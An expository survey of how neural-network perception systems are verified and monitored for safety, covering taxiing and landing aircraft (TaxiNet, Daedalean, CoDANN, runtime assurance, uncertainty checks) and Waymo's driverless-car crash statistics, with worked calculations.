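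The controller's steering angle in degrees is −0.74 times the estimated offset in metres, minus 0.44 times the estimated heading in degrees. An aircraft that seems to be 2 metres to one side and pointing 5 degrees further out therefore gets a steering angle of −3.7 degrees. If the possible pictures in one cell give estimated offsets from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, the steering angle varies by 0.74 degrees, and the proof has to follow all the resulting paths.

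Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline, unless it starts near the edge and pointing outwards. The result is inconclusive for those starting positions, though the aircraft probably would not have time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

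But the proof concerns a much simpler system than TaxiNet. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), a follow-up, lists two simplifications that made the proof feasible. The researchers reduced the pictures from 200 × 360 in colour to 8 × 16 in grey, which cut each one from 216,000 numbers to 128, and they replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. All the training pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore does not cover the morning light or moving shadows that caused many failures in the simulator search.

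The proof also covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, the researchers calculated the distance from each training picture to the closest picture the generator could produce. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from black to white, although the difference is usually spread over the whole picture. This is a good way to compare generators, and the researchers used it to identify one that drew only the gaps between the centre line dashes. It does not extend the proof to real pictures, because the network might respond differently to a real picture than to the closest generated one.

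The first verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed pictures when its two extra inputs were near the ends of their range. Katz and colleagues narrowed that range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] and verified the system again. This was reasonable, since a flawed picture is not a view of a runway. But which inputs the proof covers now depends partly on someone's judgement of which pictures look right, which nobody had been able to write down as a formula.

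### Replacing the network with its error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of York and Boeing measured how often the full-size TaxiNet gives each wrong answer. They put those frequencies into a model of the taxiing aircraft, in place of the camera images and the network.

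They ran the network on 11,108 pictures with known positions and sorted its estimates into five classes of offset and three of heading. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Pictures | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true state, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees from it. This takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The model's size depends on the number of classes, not the number of weights, so the network can be any size.

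A smaller example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that the network misreads 5% of frames, independently of each other, and that the aircraft leaves the taxiway if it misreads two in a row. After each frame, 95% of the aircraft still on the taxiway have a correct latest frame. The misread column receives 5% of those whose previous frame was correct, and 5% of those whose previous frame was misread depart:

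| After frame | Latest frame correct | Latest frame misread | Departed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.00% | 5.00% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.00% | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 94.76% | 4.75% | 0.49% |
| 30 | 88.84% | 4.45% | 6.70% |

A network that is right 95% of the time therefore steers the aircraft off the taxiway in about one run in 15. Without this calculation, open-loop accuracy is a poor guide to closed-loop risk.

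The published model has more states but works in the same way. Its probabilities imply that an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight ahead gets the correct command, to go straight, only 61% of the time. It gets an unnecessary right turn 27% of the time, and then has a 3.7% chance of another right turn, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. The chance of failure after two commands is therefore about 1%. This is partly because the model is coarse, with a single turn moving the aircraft by a whole class of heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer classes. Until then, the model is better for comparing designs than for predicting how often an aircraft would leave a taxiway.

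### What glare does to the calculation

The calculation also assumes that each frame is drawn independently from a fixed set of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption, but it rarely holds for a camera. If low sun spoils one frame, it will probably spoil the next.

Suppose that the network in the small example still misreads 5% of frames overall, but that each misread frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so that glare lasts for five frames on average. The probability of two misreads in a row within 30 frames rises from 6.7% to 24%. If glare instead lasts for the whole run, 5% of runs consist entirely of misread frames and the others have none. The overall probability then falls to 5%, but every aircraft that taxis into the sun leaves the taxiway.

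The table of error rates is the same in all three cases, so engineers cannot use it to tell which case applies. They would need to record sequences of frames from whole taxi runs, measure how often one error follows another, and include the state of the previous frame in the model. This is feasible, but it takes many more runs than testing on separate pictures, because a thousand frames from one sunny afternoon may provide only one independent observation of glare.

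The same assumption affects a safeguard that the researchers added. They looked for patterns of values inside the network that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and used these patterns as a guard during operation. If the guard rejects a picture, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the pictures. On those, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading classes and from 62% to 66% for offset classes. In the model, the probabilities of failure were lower with the guard, and the probability of aborting was very small. However, the chance of three rejections in a row is 0.6% if frames are independent, but 11% if each rejection is followed by another 80% of the time.

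The error rates are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but their software could not handle models longer than four steps within two hours. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never read a left heading as a right one in 2,101 pictures, but by the 3/p formula, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, which is too high to ignore in a system that takes many pictures a minute.

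### Watching the network during operation

None of these methods comes close to showing that TaxiNet is safe by itself. Darren Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, started from the assumption that nobody could yet show this. Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, used runtime assurance, as NASA had with the F-15's limiter, and followed ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft that contain functions too complex to verify. His demonstration, which used Boeing's taxiing system, has four parts:

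- **The monitors.** Three conventional programs estimate the aircraft's offset without the network. One adds up velocity measurements from GPS, one finds the centre line in the camera picture by detecting edges, and one adds up measured accelerations. A selector normally uses GPS. It changes to the camera program if that has a smaller expected error, and to the accelerations if the other two are unavailable.
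- **The decision rule.** A contingency manager compares the aircraft's position, and the place where it would stop if it braked now, with limits around the centre line. It then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.
- **The backup.** The aircraft brakes. No second steering system is necessary, because a taxiing aircraft can simply stop, which the F-15 could not do.
- **The return.** A fourth monitor checks whether the current picture resembles the network's training data. If it does, the manager can lift a slow or halt command, and the network continues to steer.

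Tools generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct. Cofer tested the system at four in the afternoon with a network trained only on morning pictures, then at noon with one trained only on afternoon pictures. The monitor intervened both times. These individual demonstrations did not measure how often the monitors miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

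*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers. That is probably right, but the taxiing example is weak in three places.

The monitors are limited by what they can sense. The camera program uses the same camera as the network, so glare or a runway crossing that hides the painted lines could make both fail at once, which is a common-cause failure. If GPS is also unavailable, only the accelerometers are left, and the error in the position estimated from them grows quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimated position out by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 2 metres after 20.

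Switching also takes time. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees away from the centre line. If the monitor takes one second to react and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 1 metre per second every second, the aircraft will travel 17.5 metres before it stops and move about 3 metres sideways. The halt command must therefore come while the aircraft is still at least 3 metres from the edge. The slow command is useful because an aircraft at half the speed moves only about 1 metre sideways before it stops, and because the network has time to improve its estimate.

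Setting the limits closer to the centre line gives more time to intervene but causes more false alarms. If a monitor runs once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand, independently each time, an aircraft that taxis for ten minutes has a 45% chance of at least one unnecessary intervention. Stopping on a runway is itself a hazard, and Cofer required the system to minimise unnecessary stops. Auto GCAS, which automatically steers aircraft away from the ground, leaves less time in exchange for fewer false alarms, because it acts only after a human pilot would have acted.

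Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because they can rely mostly on GPS and a map of the runway. But a network is most useful where conventional sensors are poor, and monitors that depend on those sensors are least reliable there too. A monitor could instead use the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, but engineers would then have to verify that estimate.

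### SafeDNN and the search for missing requirements

The patterns that Păsăreanu and colleagues used as a guard came from earlier work on SafeDNN, a NASA Ames project to make systems with neural networks safe, robust and interpretable. In *SafeDNN*, Corina Păsăreanu describes the project's methods, several of which are meant to recover a description of a network's behaviour from the trained network.

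In property inference, a program runs the network on many inputs and records which internal units are on and which are off. It then looks for rules of the form "if these units are on and those are off, the output is always X". A verifier such as Reluplex can try to prove each rule, or engineers can count how many examples support it. For a collision avoidance network, one inferred rule was that the output is "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away and its direction and both aircraft's speeds are within stated limits.

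Such a rule describes what the network does, not what it should do, so it is not the low-level requirement that networks lack. An engineer still has to decide whether "clear of conflict" is right in that region. The rules are more clearly useful for speeding up proofs. To prove that condition A always leads to output B, a verifier can prove that A always produces a certain pattern of units, and separately that the pattern always produces B. This method settled a property that the verifier had timed out trying to prove in one piece.

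The researchers explained such patterns by connecting them to features of the scene that a person can understand. They tested a network that detects cars in pictures from a video game. It failed on 34.7% of one set of scenes, but on 87.2% of those that matched a rule about the car's position, distance and model. An engineer can use such a rule to choose new training pictures, much as Fremont and colleagues did by inspecting graphs.

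The project developed a method for checking that small changes to an image cannot change its classification. On the networks compared, it was about a thousand times faster than one exact method and ten thousand times faster than another, but it returned no answer in 3% to 5% of cases. Another tool estimates what fraction of the inputs in a region lead to a given output. Its estimates for the collision avoidance networks showed that small input changes rarely affected "clear of conflict" but were more likely to affect three of the turn advisories. Random sampling gave similar figures but missed some cases where the probability of error was small but not zero.

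*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann of another group at Ames, extends their statistical analysis tools to help such a system meet European assurance objectives for machine learning.

### Copilot, a language for writing monitors

A monitor that guards an unverified network must be reliable, so NASA and Galois developed Copilot, a programming language for writing monitors. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) explain it with a thermostat in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. The programmer defines a stream of temperature readings, a second stream that averages five of them, and two triggers that turn the heating on if the average is below 18 degrees and off if it is above 21. Copilot translates this into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and has no loops.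 A taxiing monitor could have the same structure, using offsets instead of temperatures and a halt command instead of the heating switch.

Copilot's translator could contain mistakes, so the researchers built a second tool, CopilotVerifier. For each monitor, it tries to prove that the C code and the original definition trigger the same actions, with the same values, for every possible sequence of inputs. It also checks that the code cannot crash, or crashes only when the original would. The work took just under a year and uncovered several bugs in Copilot, including one that made the sign function return 1 instead of 0 when given zero.

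The proof verifies the code but does not validate the monitor's definition. For example, the thermostat's average starts as five copies of 19.5 degrees. If the first reading is 38.2 degrees, the average becomes 23.2 and the heating turns off, but only at the next step, because the code checks the average before it stores the new reading. The original definition has the same delay, so the proof succeeds. The engineer who wrote the monitor has to judge whether one step is too late for an aircraft near the edge of a runway. Galois chose Copilot for the runtime monitoring part of its own project in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme.

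### From NASA Ames to the regulator and Stanford

On 7 August 2025, Adrian Agogino of NASA Ames spoke at an online FAA meeting on the agency's plans for AI. NASA's record of the talk, Agogino (2025), *AI Verification Tools*, describes it as a summary of AI research by the Robust Software Engineering group, which runs SafeDNN, as it relates to the FAA's challenges. The record does not name individual tools, and it is not evidence that the FAA has accepted any of them for certification.

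On 20 August 2026, NASA announced an award to Stanford University for a project called "Safety Across Lifecycle of Learning-Enabled Avionics Systems: Safety Data Flywheel". Somil Bansal leads the four-year project, which aims to develop avionics that use machine learning and to strengthen their safety throughout their operation. NASA hopes the project will help create a framework for bringing such systems into US airspace. The award is one of four that total about $30 million, and NASA has not published the amount for this project. A separate award in the same round funds Stanford research on aircraft noise. NASA says that universities set their own research agendas under the programme.

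The project follows an earlier Stanford-led one, which the University of New Mexico's *NASA Picks Oishi to Join Multi-Institutional Team* (2020) describes as developing tools to ensure that machine learning in unmanned aircraft works as expected. The earlier team was one of five that shared $32.8 million in that round of awards. The error-rate model of TaxiNet assumes that the mix of pictures the network receives never changes, and the new project addresses this weakness by emphasizing the whole lifetime of a system. But if the system retrains its network on data from operation, the researchers will also have to show how much of the evidence for one version still applies to the next.

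## Camera-based landing and the assurance of learning from data

An aircraft on final approach cannot stop when a monitor detects a problem, as a taxiing aircraft can. Landing is also the phase of flight in which small private aircraft have the most accidents, 41% of the total according to European figures. Daedalean, a Zurich company, developed a camera system that guides a pilot down to any hard-surface runway without radio beacons on the ground. Unlike Boeing with TaxiNet, Daedalean intended to sell its system, so it needed a way to convince regulators.

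The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Daedalean on this problem and published their first joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), in March 2020. The report used the landing system as its main example. A second project ended in May 2021 and dealt with moving a trained network onto an aircraft's computer and fitting it into a larger system. The current edition of *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) states that it is not binding advice. EASA later used the landing system as an example in its own provisional guidance.

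The FAA then spent a year with Daedalean applying the CoDANN method to the landing system and testing it in flight. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. Daedalean wrote this report for the FAA, so the judgment that the system "performed well" is the developer's own.

The system turns a picture into landing guidance in four steps:

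- A detector network searches each 12-megapixel picture for runways, and ordinary software tracks them from one picture to the next.
- A second network receives a small crop around the chosen runway. It estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its two sides, with an uncertainty for each.
- Ordinary software converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation. It needs the runway's width from a database, because a single camera cannot distinguish a wide runway far away from a narrow one nearby.
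- A filter smooths the result by combining each new estimate with a prediction from earlier ones.

### Turning requirements into data

Aviation engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests cover larger parts of the system up the right. The CoDANN reports add a second dip, which makes a W. The first dip covers data and training, and ends with a check of the trained network. The second covers moving the network to the aircraft's computer, and ends with another check.

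The process starts with the operational design domain. Daedalean's system should work between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, at 2.5 to 8 degrees above it, in visibility of at least 4 kilometres and with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon. Some of the resulting requirements concern ordinary software, such as a limit of 5 milliseconds for one run of the network, and DO-178C covers those. Others concern data. For example, the network must find runways in pictures within a stated range of brightness, so engineers have to collect pictures across that range.

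Data requirements partly make up for the missing low-level requirements. A reviewer still cannot judge whether a weight is right, but can judge whether the examples that produced it cover the design domain. Coverage is hard to judge because the domain has many parameters. Balduzzi and colleagues list 16, including distance, roll, season, terrain and runway width. If engineers split each into only two bands, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. The project's 200,000 real pictures would supply about three for each if they were spread evenly, but they come from only 14 airports, so many combinations probably have none. Covering every pair of bands is much easier because there are only 480 pairs, but a failure that needs three conditions at once could then go undetected.

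People must also mark the runway in every picture, which takes a trained annotator about 20 seconds per picture, or about 1,100 hours for the whole collection. A consistent labelling mistake is worse than a large random one, because the network will learn it and a test labelled by the same annotators will count the wrong answer as right. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing labels with an independent source, such as satellite positions. Their developers inspect a random sample of each batch and may accept or reject the batch, but may not correct it. Another 30,000 pictures come from a simulator, which supplies exact labels, but these pictures differ somewhat from those a real camera would take.

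### When is a picture unseen?

Engineers train a network on one set of pictures and compare versions on a second, called the validation set. Each time they keep the version that scores better, they fit the network a little more closely to the validation set. The W-shaped process therefore requires a third set, the test set, which the engineers don't see until they have chosen the final network.

Keeping these sets separate matters at least as much as making them large. The camera takes six pictures a second, so a picture that engineers hold back at random usually has a near-duplicate in the training set. Daedalean held back pictures in several ways and compared the errors partway through training. The table covers one of the six numbers, the distance in the picture between the near end of the runway and the point where its sides would meet if extended. If the predicted uncertainties were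 right, about 68% of errors would be within one standard deviation.

| Pictures held back | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded by 5% of pictures (pixels) | Within one predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Whole approaches at Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Whole approaches at Valkaria, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Whole approaches at Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
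| Whole runways | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error was more than ten times larger on new runways than on random pictures. Further training may have narrowed the gap, but anyone who looked only at the first row would not have known about it.

Balduzzi and colleagues did not collect or annotate a test set, because the system was still being designed and a suitable set would have cost too much. This is understandable, but their demonstration of the process left out the step that gives an unbiased measure of accuracy.

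### From the training computer to the aircraft

After engineers check the trained network, they move it to the aircraft's computer, which usually has different hardware and software. They may also round the weights to save memory and time. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and engineers store each in 8 bits, which allows 256 values about 0.008 apart. Rounding then changes each weight by at most about 0.0039. In a unit that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, the changes would mostly cancel and typically total about 0.07, but in the worst case they could total 3.9.

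Engineers have to measure accuracy again on the converted network and check its speed and memory use. Many networks run on graphics processors, which raise their own certification problems. Cima and colleagues examine these problems in an appendix they added in 2024. At the end of the process, an independent check confirms that nobody used the test set for training and that the data still match the requirements.

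### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, two FAA staff watched the system from inside a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. The aircraft made 18 test approaches on two flights:

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway during sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Good guidance on two, none on two |
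| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Good guidance, despite severe glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began at 1.4 nautical miles, then later and later as it grew dark, but always beyond 1 |

On the first approach, the system's guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite navigation track for most of the descent. At one nautical mile, that angle amounts to about 10 metres. The satellite positions could also be off by 10 metres, so the tests could not measure the system's accuracy much more finely than that.

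The brief losses during sharp turns show why engineers need to test on the target computer. The prototype's processor was so slow that the detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds, and between runs the software had to estimate where the runway had moved in the picture. The database's runway width for Vero Beach 12R was slightly wrong, so the system underestimated both distance and height. It still got the angle of descent right because the two errors were in proportion.

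On the two approaches without guidance, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to settle on the right one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it correctly withheld guidance. While cruising between airports, it also briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with a line at each end. The FAA pilots reported that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could still see. Daedalean had switched off the component that detects unfamiliar images because it was unfinished.

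All this helps find faults, but 18 approaches are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if none of them had produced dangerous guidance, they would support only the claim that fewer than about 15% of such approaches do.

### What a generalisation bound can promise

CoDANN looks to learning theory for a guarantee about pictures that nobody has collected. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do in use than it did in training. One of the simplest applies when each answer is either right or wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ,

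error rate in use ≤ error rate in training + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training pictures, drawn independently from the operational profile, and M is the number of different networks that the training could have produced.

For a single network chosen in advance, the chance that its error rate on n random pictures is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). Training chooses among M networks, and the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most M × e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the second term of the formula.

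Each copy of Daedalean's network for the runway's outline has about 2.25 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, there are 2 to the power of 72 million possible networks, so ln M is about 50 million. With 200,000 pictures, the second term is √(50,000,000 / 400,000), or about 11. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no guarantee. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take 250 billion independent pictures, which one annotator would need about 158,000 years to annotate. Daedalean also trained on altered copies of its pictures, about 100 million in total. These are not independent, but even if they were, the term would still be 0.5.

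The bound is so loose because it must hold for every possible setting of the weights, including those that memorise the training pictures and fail on everything else. Training usually finds much better settings. Theorists have derived tighter bounds by accounting for how training chooses the weights, but these are generally still far above the failure rates that aviation requires. Balduzzi and colleagues are right that enough data can make the gap as small as anyone likes, but a network of this size would need more than anyone could practically collect.

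### What a test set can support

A held-out test set avoids the problem because the network is already fixed when engineers test it, so M is 1. With 2,000 independent pictures and 95% confidence, the second term falls to 0.027, however many weights the network has. If engineers use the same pictures to choose the best of ten finished versions, the term rises only to 0.036. If the network makes no mistakes on the 2,000 pictures, the 3/p formula gives an upper bound of 0.15% on its error rate.

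As with TaxiNet, though, pictures from the same run are not independent. A 90-second approach yields about 540 pictures, so 2,000 could come from just four approaches in the same weather. If engineers count each approach as one observation, 40 approaches without a failure support a failure rate of at most 7% per approach. For a claim about airports new to the network, each airport counts as one observation. Success at 14 new airports would support a failure rate of at most 19%, and supporting a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 airports. A test set can therefore justify using a network as an aid to a pilot who is watching the runway, but not as a landing system whose failure would be catastrophic.

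### Runway corners with an uncertainty

A low average error rate also does little to help a pilot if the system gives no warning when its estimates are bad. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate the positions of a runway's four corners in an image and the uncertainty of each estimate. The team came from Stanford University and the Airbus subsidiary A³, which funded the work.

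For each corner, the network scores every cell of a coarse grid. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes the weighted average of the cells' positions. If neighbouring cells at positions 10, 11 and 12 have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the estimate is 11.2, which is more precise than the grid.

The network also outputs a standard deviation, σ, for each coordinate. Nobody can label a picture with the correct uncertainty, so the training has to produce it indirectly. In its standard form, the penalty for an error of e pixels is

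e² / 2σ² + ln σ.

For an error of 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.00 if σ is 1, 1.19 if σ is 2, and 1.51 if σ is 4. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical size of the errors in similar pictures. A small σ makes the penalty too large when the estimate is wrong, while a large σ adds to the penalty whatever the error.

Valentin and colleagues tested three versions on 1,261 pictures. The versions averaged errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. All three versions could process at least 30 pictures a second on a laptop.

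They then tested calibration, checking whether events with a predicted probability of, say, 90% happen 90% of the time. For each probability, they calculated the range that should contain that share of the true positions and counted how many fell inside it. The match was close, but the network was slightly overconfident, so they suggest increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the true standard deviation is 20% larger than predicted. The difference is minor in the middle of the distribution, where about 60% of the errors fall within one predicted standard deviation instead of 68%. It matters much more for the rare large errors, on which safety depends. An error of more than five predicted standard deviations should occur about six times in 10 million estimates, but it would occur about three times in 100,000, more than 50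 times as often. The test contained only about 10,000 coordinates, too few to measure either rate.

### A check from satellite navigation

Satellite navigation receivers often pick up more satellites than they need to calculate a position. If the extra signals disagree with the calculated position, at least one signal must be faulty. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners. Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two coordinates' worth of spare information. The check has four steps:

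1. Find the position and orientation that best fit the four estimated corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
2. Calculate where the real corners of the runway would appear from there.
3. Divide each difference from the estimated corners by its predicted standard deviation, square it, and add up the results.
4. Reject the estimate if the total is above a threshold.

If the uncertainties are right and the errors are independent, the total exceeds a threshold t with probability of about e^(−t/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore rejects one good picture in a thousand, which at 30 pictures a second means a false alarm every 33 seconds. Raising the threshold to 27.6 makes false alarms a thousand times rarer but lets larger errors through.

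The researchers had noticed the network placing the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits two correct corners and two that are so badly wrong. When they introduced the same mistake into all the validation pictures, the totals were clearly separate from those for normal estimates. They tested only this fault, which is easy to detect because it distorts the runway's shape.

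The check also depends on calibration. If the network understates its errors by 20%, a threshold of 13.8 causes about eight times as many false alarms. In the formula Valentin and colleagues use, a larger σ makes the total smaller, so a faulty estimate is more likely to pass. They nevertheless prefer uncertainties that are slightly too large, because they say this keeps the check sensitive to faults.

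### Proof from the geometry of a camera

A more ambitious alternative is to prove that the landing is safe. *NNLander-VeriF*, presented at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium, is a framework for formally verifying vision-based autonomous landing. Any such proof needs an exact link between the aircraft's position and the camera image. Sydney Katz and her colleagues supplied this link for TaxiNet by training a second network to generate the images from the aircraft's position.

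Camera geometry can link an aircraft's position to how the runway appears in the picture, without any training. A simple camera shows a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead at f × X/Z pixels from the centre of the picture, where f is a constant of the camera. If f is 4,000, a runway 23 metres wide and one nautical mile away is about 50 pixels across. Engineers can calculate the runway's outline this way for every position in a stated range, then use a verifier to bound the network's output for all the resulting pictures.

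This gives a clearer guarantee than a trained picture generator, because the formula covers every position and nobody has to judge whether its pictures look right. But a proof based on the formula assumes that the runway is a flat rectangle of known size, that the camera matches the formula exactly, and that the aircraft moves as the equations predict. Above all, it assumes that the picture contains an idealised runway and little else. The proof does not cover glare, trees in front of a runway corner, or a river with two bridges.

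### Pictures unlike the training data

The main objection to relying on predicted uncertainties is that a network learns them from the same pictures as everything else. On an unfamiliar picture, both the estimate and its uncertainty may be wrong. Valentin and colleagues accept this and warn that a network can then be highly confident and severely mistaken. Their test gives little indication of how often this happens, because they split a single dataset at random, so pictures of the same runway can appear in both the training and test sets. The test is therefore similar to the first row of Daedalean's table, where the uncertainties also looked good.

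The last row of that table suggests the objection is serious. Only 27% of errors on new runways were within one predicted standard deviation, which implies the typical error was about three times as large as predicted.

One answer is for Daedalean to limit the system to runways in its training data, which it could do by leaving all others out of the runway database the system already needs. This would probably remove the worst errors, but the network's uncertainty estimates were almost as poor at Brno, where it had trained on other approaches to the same runway.

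The RAIM check offers better protection because it compares the network's output with the known shape of the runway. If errors in the corners were three times as large as predicted but still independent, a threshold of 13.8 would reject nearly half of all pictures, which would be irritating but not dangerous. However, errors on an unfamiliar picture may well be related. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they match the known shape perfectly and the check accepts them. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect a fault when all the errors are perfectly correlated. It could not work on the output of Daedalean's network, which gives six numbers for six unknowns and so leaves nothing to compare.

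Daedalean addressed this by detecting unfamiliar pictures directly. One monitor checks simple properties such as brightness and sharpness. Another runs four copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights, and rejects a picture if their outputs are too uncertain or too far apart. This should catch some problems that nobody thought to list. But the four copies have the same design and training data, so they may make the same mistake. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that engineers must justify assuming that they won't.

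The strongest check is a separate sensor. Satellite navigation would easily show that the aircraft was lining up with the wrong runway, and Daedalean's design uses a rough satellite position to confirm that a runway should be in view. However, one purpose of the FAA project was to test whether the camera could serve as a backup when satellite signals fail or are jammed. This check would then be unavailable, though a pilot who can see the runway could take its place. Daedalean also studied a version for aircraft with no pilot, which would need another independent way to find the runway.

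## Self-driving cars and the measurement of failure rates

Eighteen approaches in Florida were too few to show how often Daedalean's landing system fails. Driverless taxis provide far more evidence. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel in the spring of 2026 alone, so researchers can count their crashes and compare them with human drivers' crashes. These counts are closed-loop evidence about the whole car, including its sensors, maps, neural networks and ordinary software, so they do not measure the reliability of any one network.

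### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive for such a comparison with human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The failure-free testing formula gives the same answer, since 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

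Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. A count of n random events has a relative 95% margin of about 1.96/√n, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injury rates take fewer miles to test because injuries are more common. The report gives a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is lower.

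By 2016, no developer's self-driving cars had driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Paddock said in a RAND statement, quoted in Fortune (2016), that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. She was right about deaths but too pessimistic about injuries. Jang (2026) recounts in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than a human benchmark after only 7.1 million miles.

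Driverless Future objects that the report counts deaths when it should count fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. The correction is small and raises the requirement to about 290 million miles. Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles is a more serious mistake. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. This amounts to 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

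### What Waymo reports

Waymo updates its comparison every few months. The edition that runs to June 2026 covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
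| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human figure as exact, so they understate the real uncertainty.

Data on Waymo's own crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires from every operator. To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leave out freeways, and divide by the miles driven. They then adjust for where in each city Waymo drives, because human injury crash rates vary widely by location. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

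For injury crashes, they also allow for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. The estimate comes from national data, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit each city. Without this correction, human drivers would have had about 700 injury crashes over the same distance, and the reduction would still be 74%.

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and injured pedestrians in 7 crashes instead of 93. They had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

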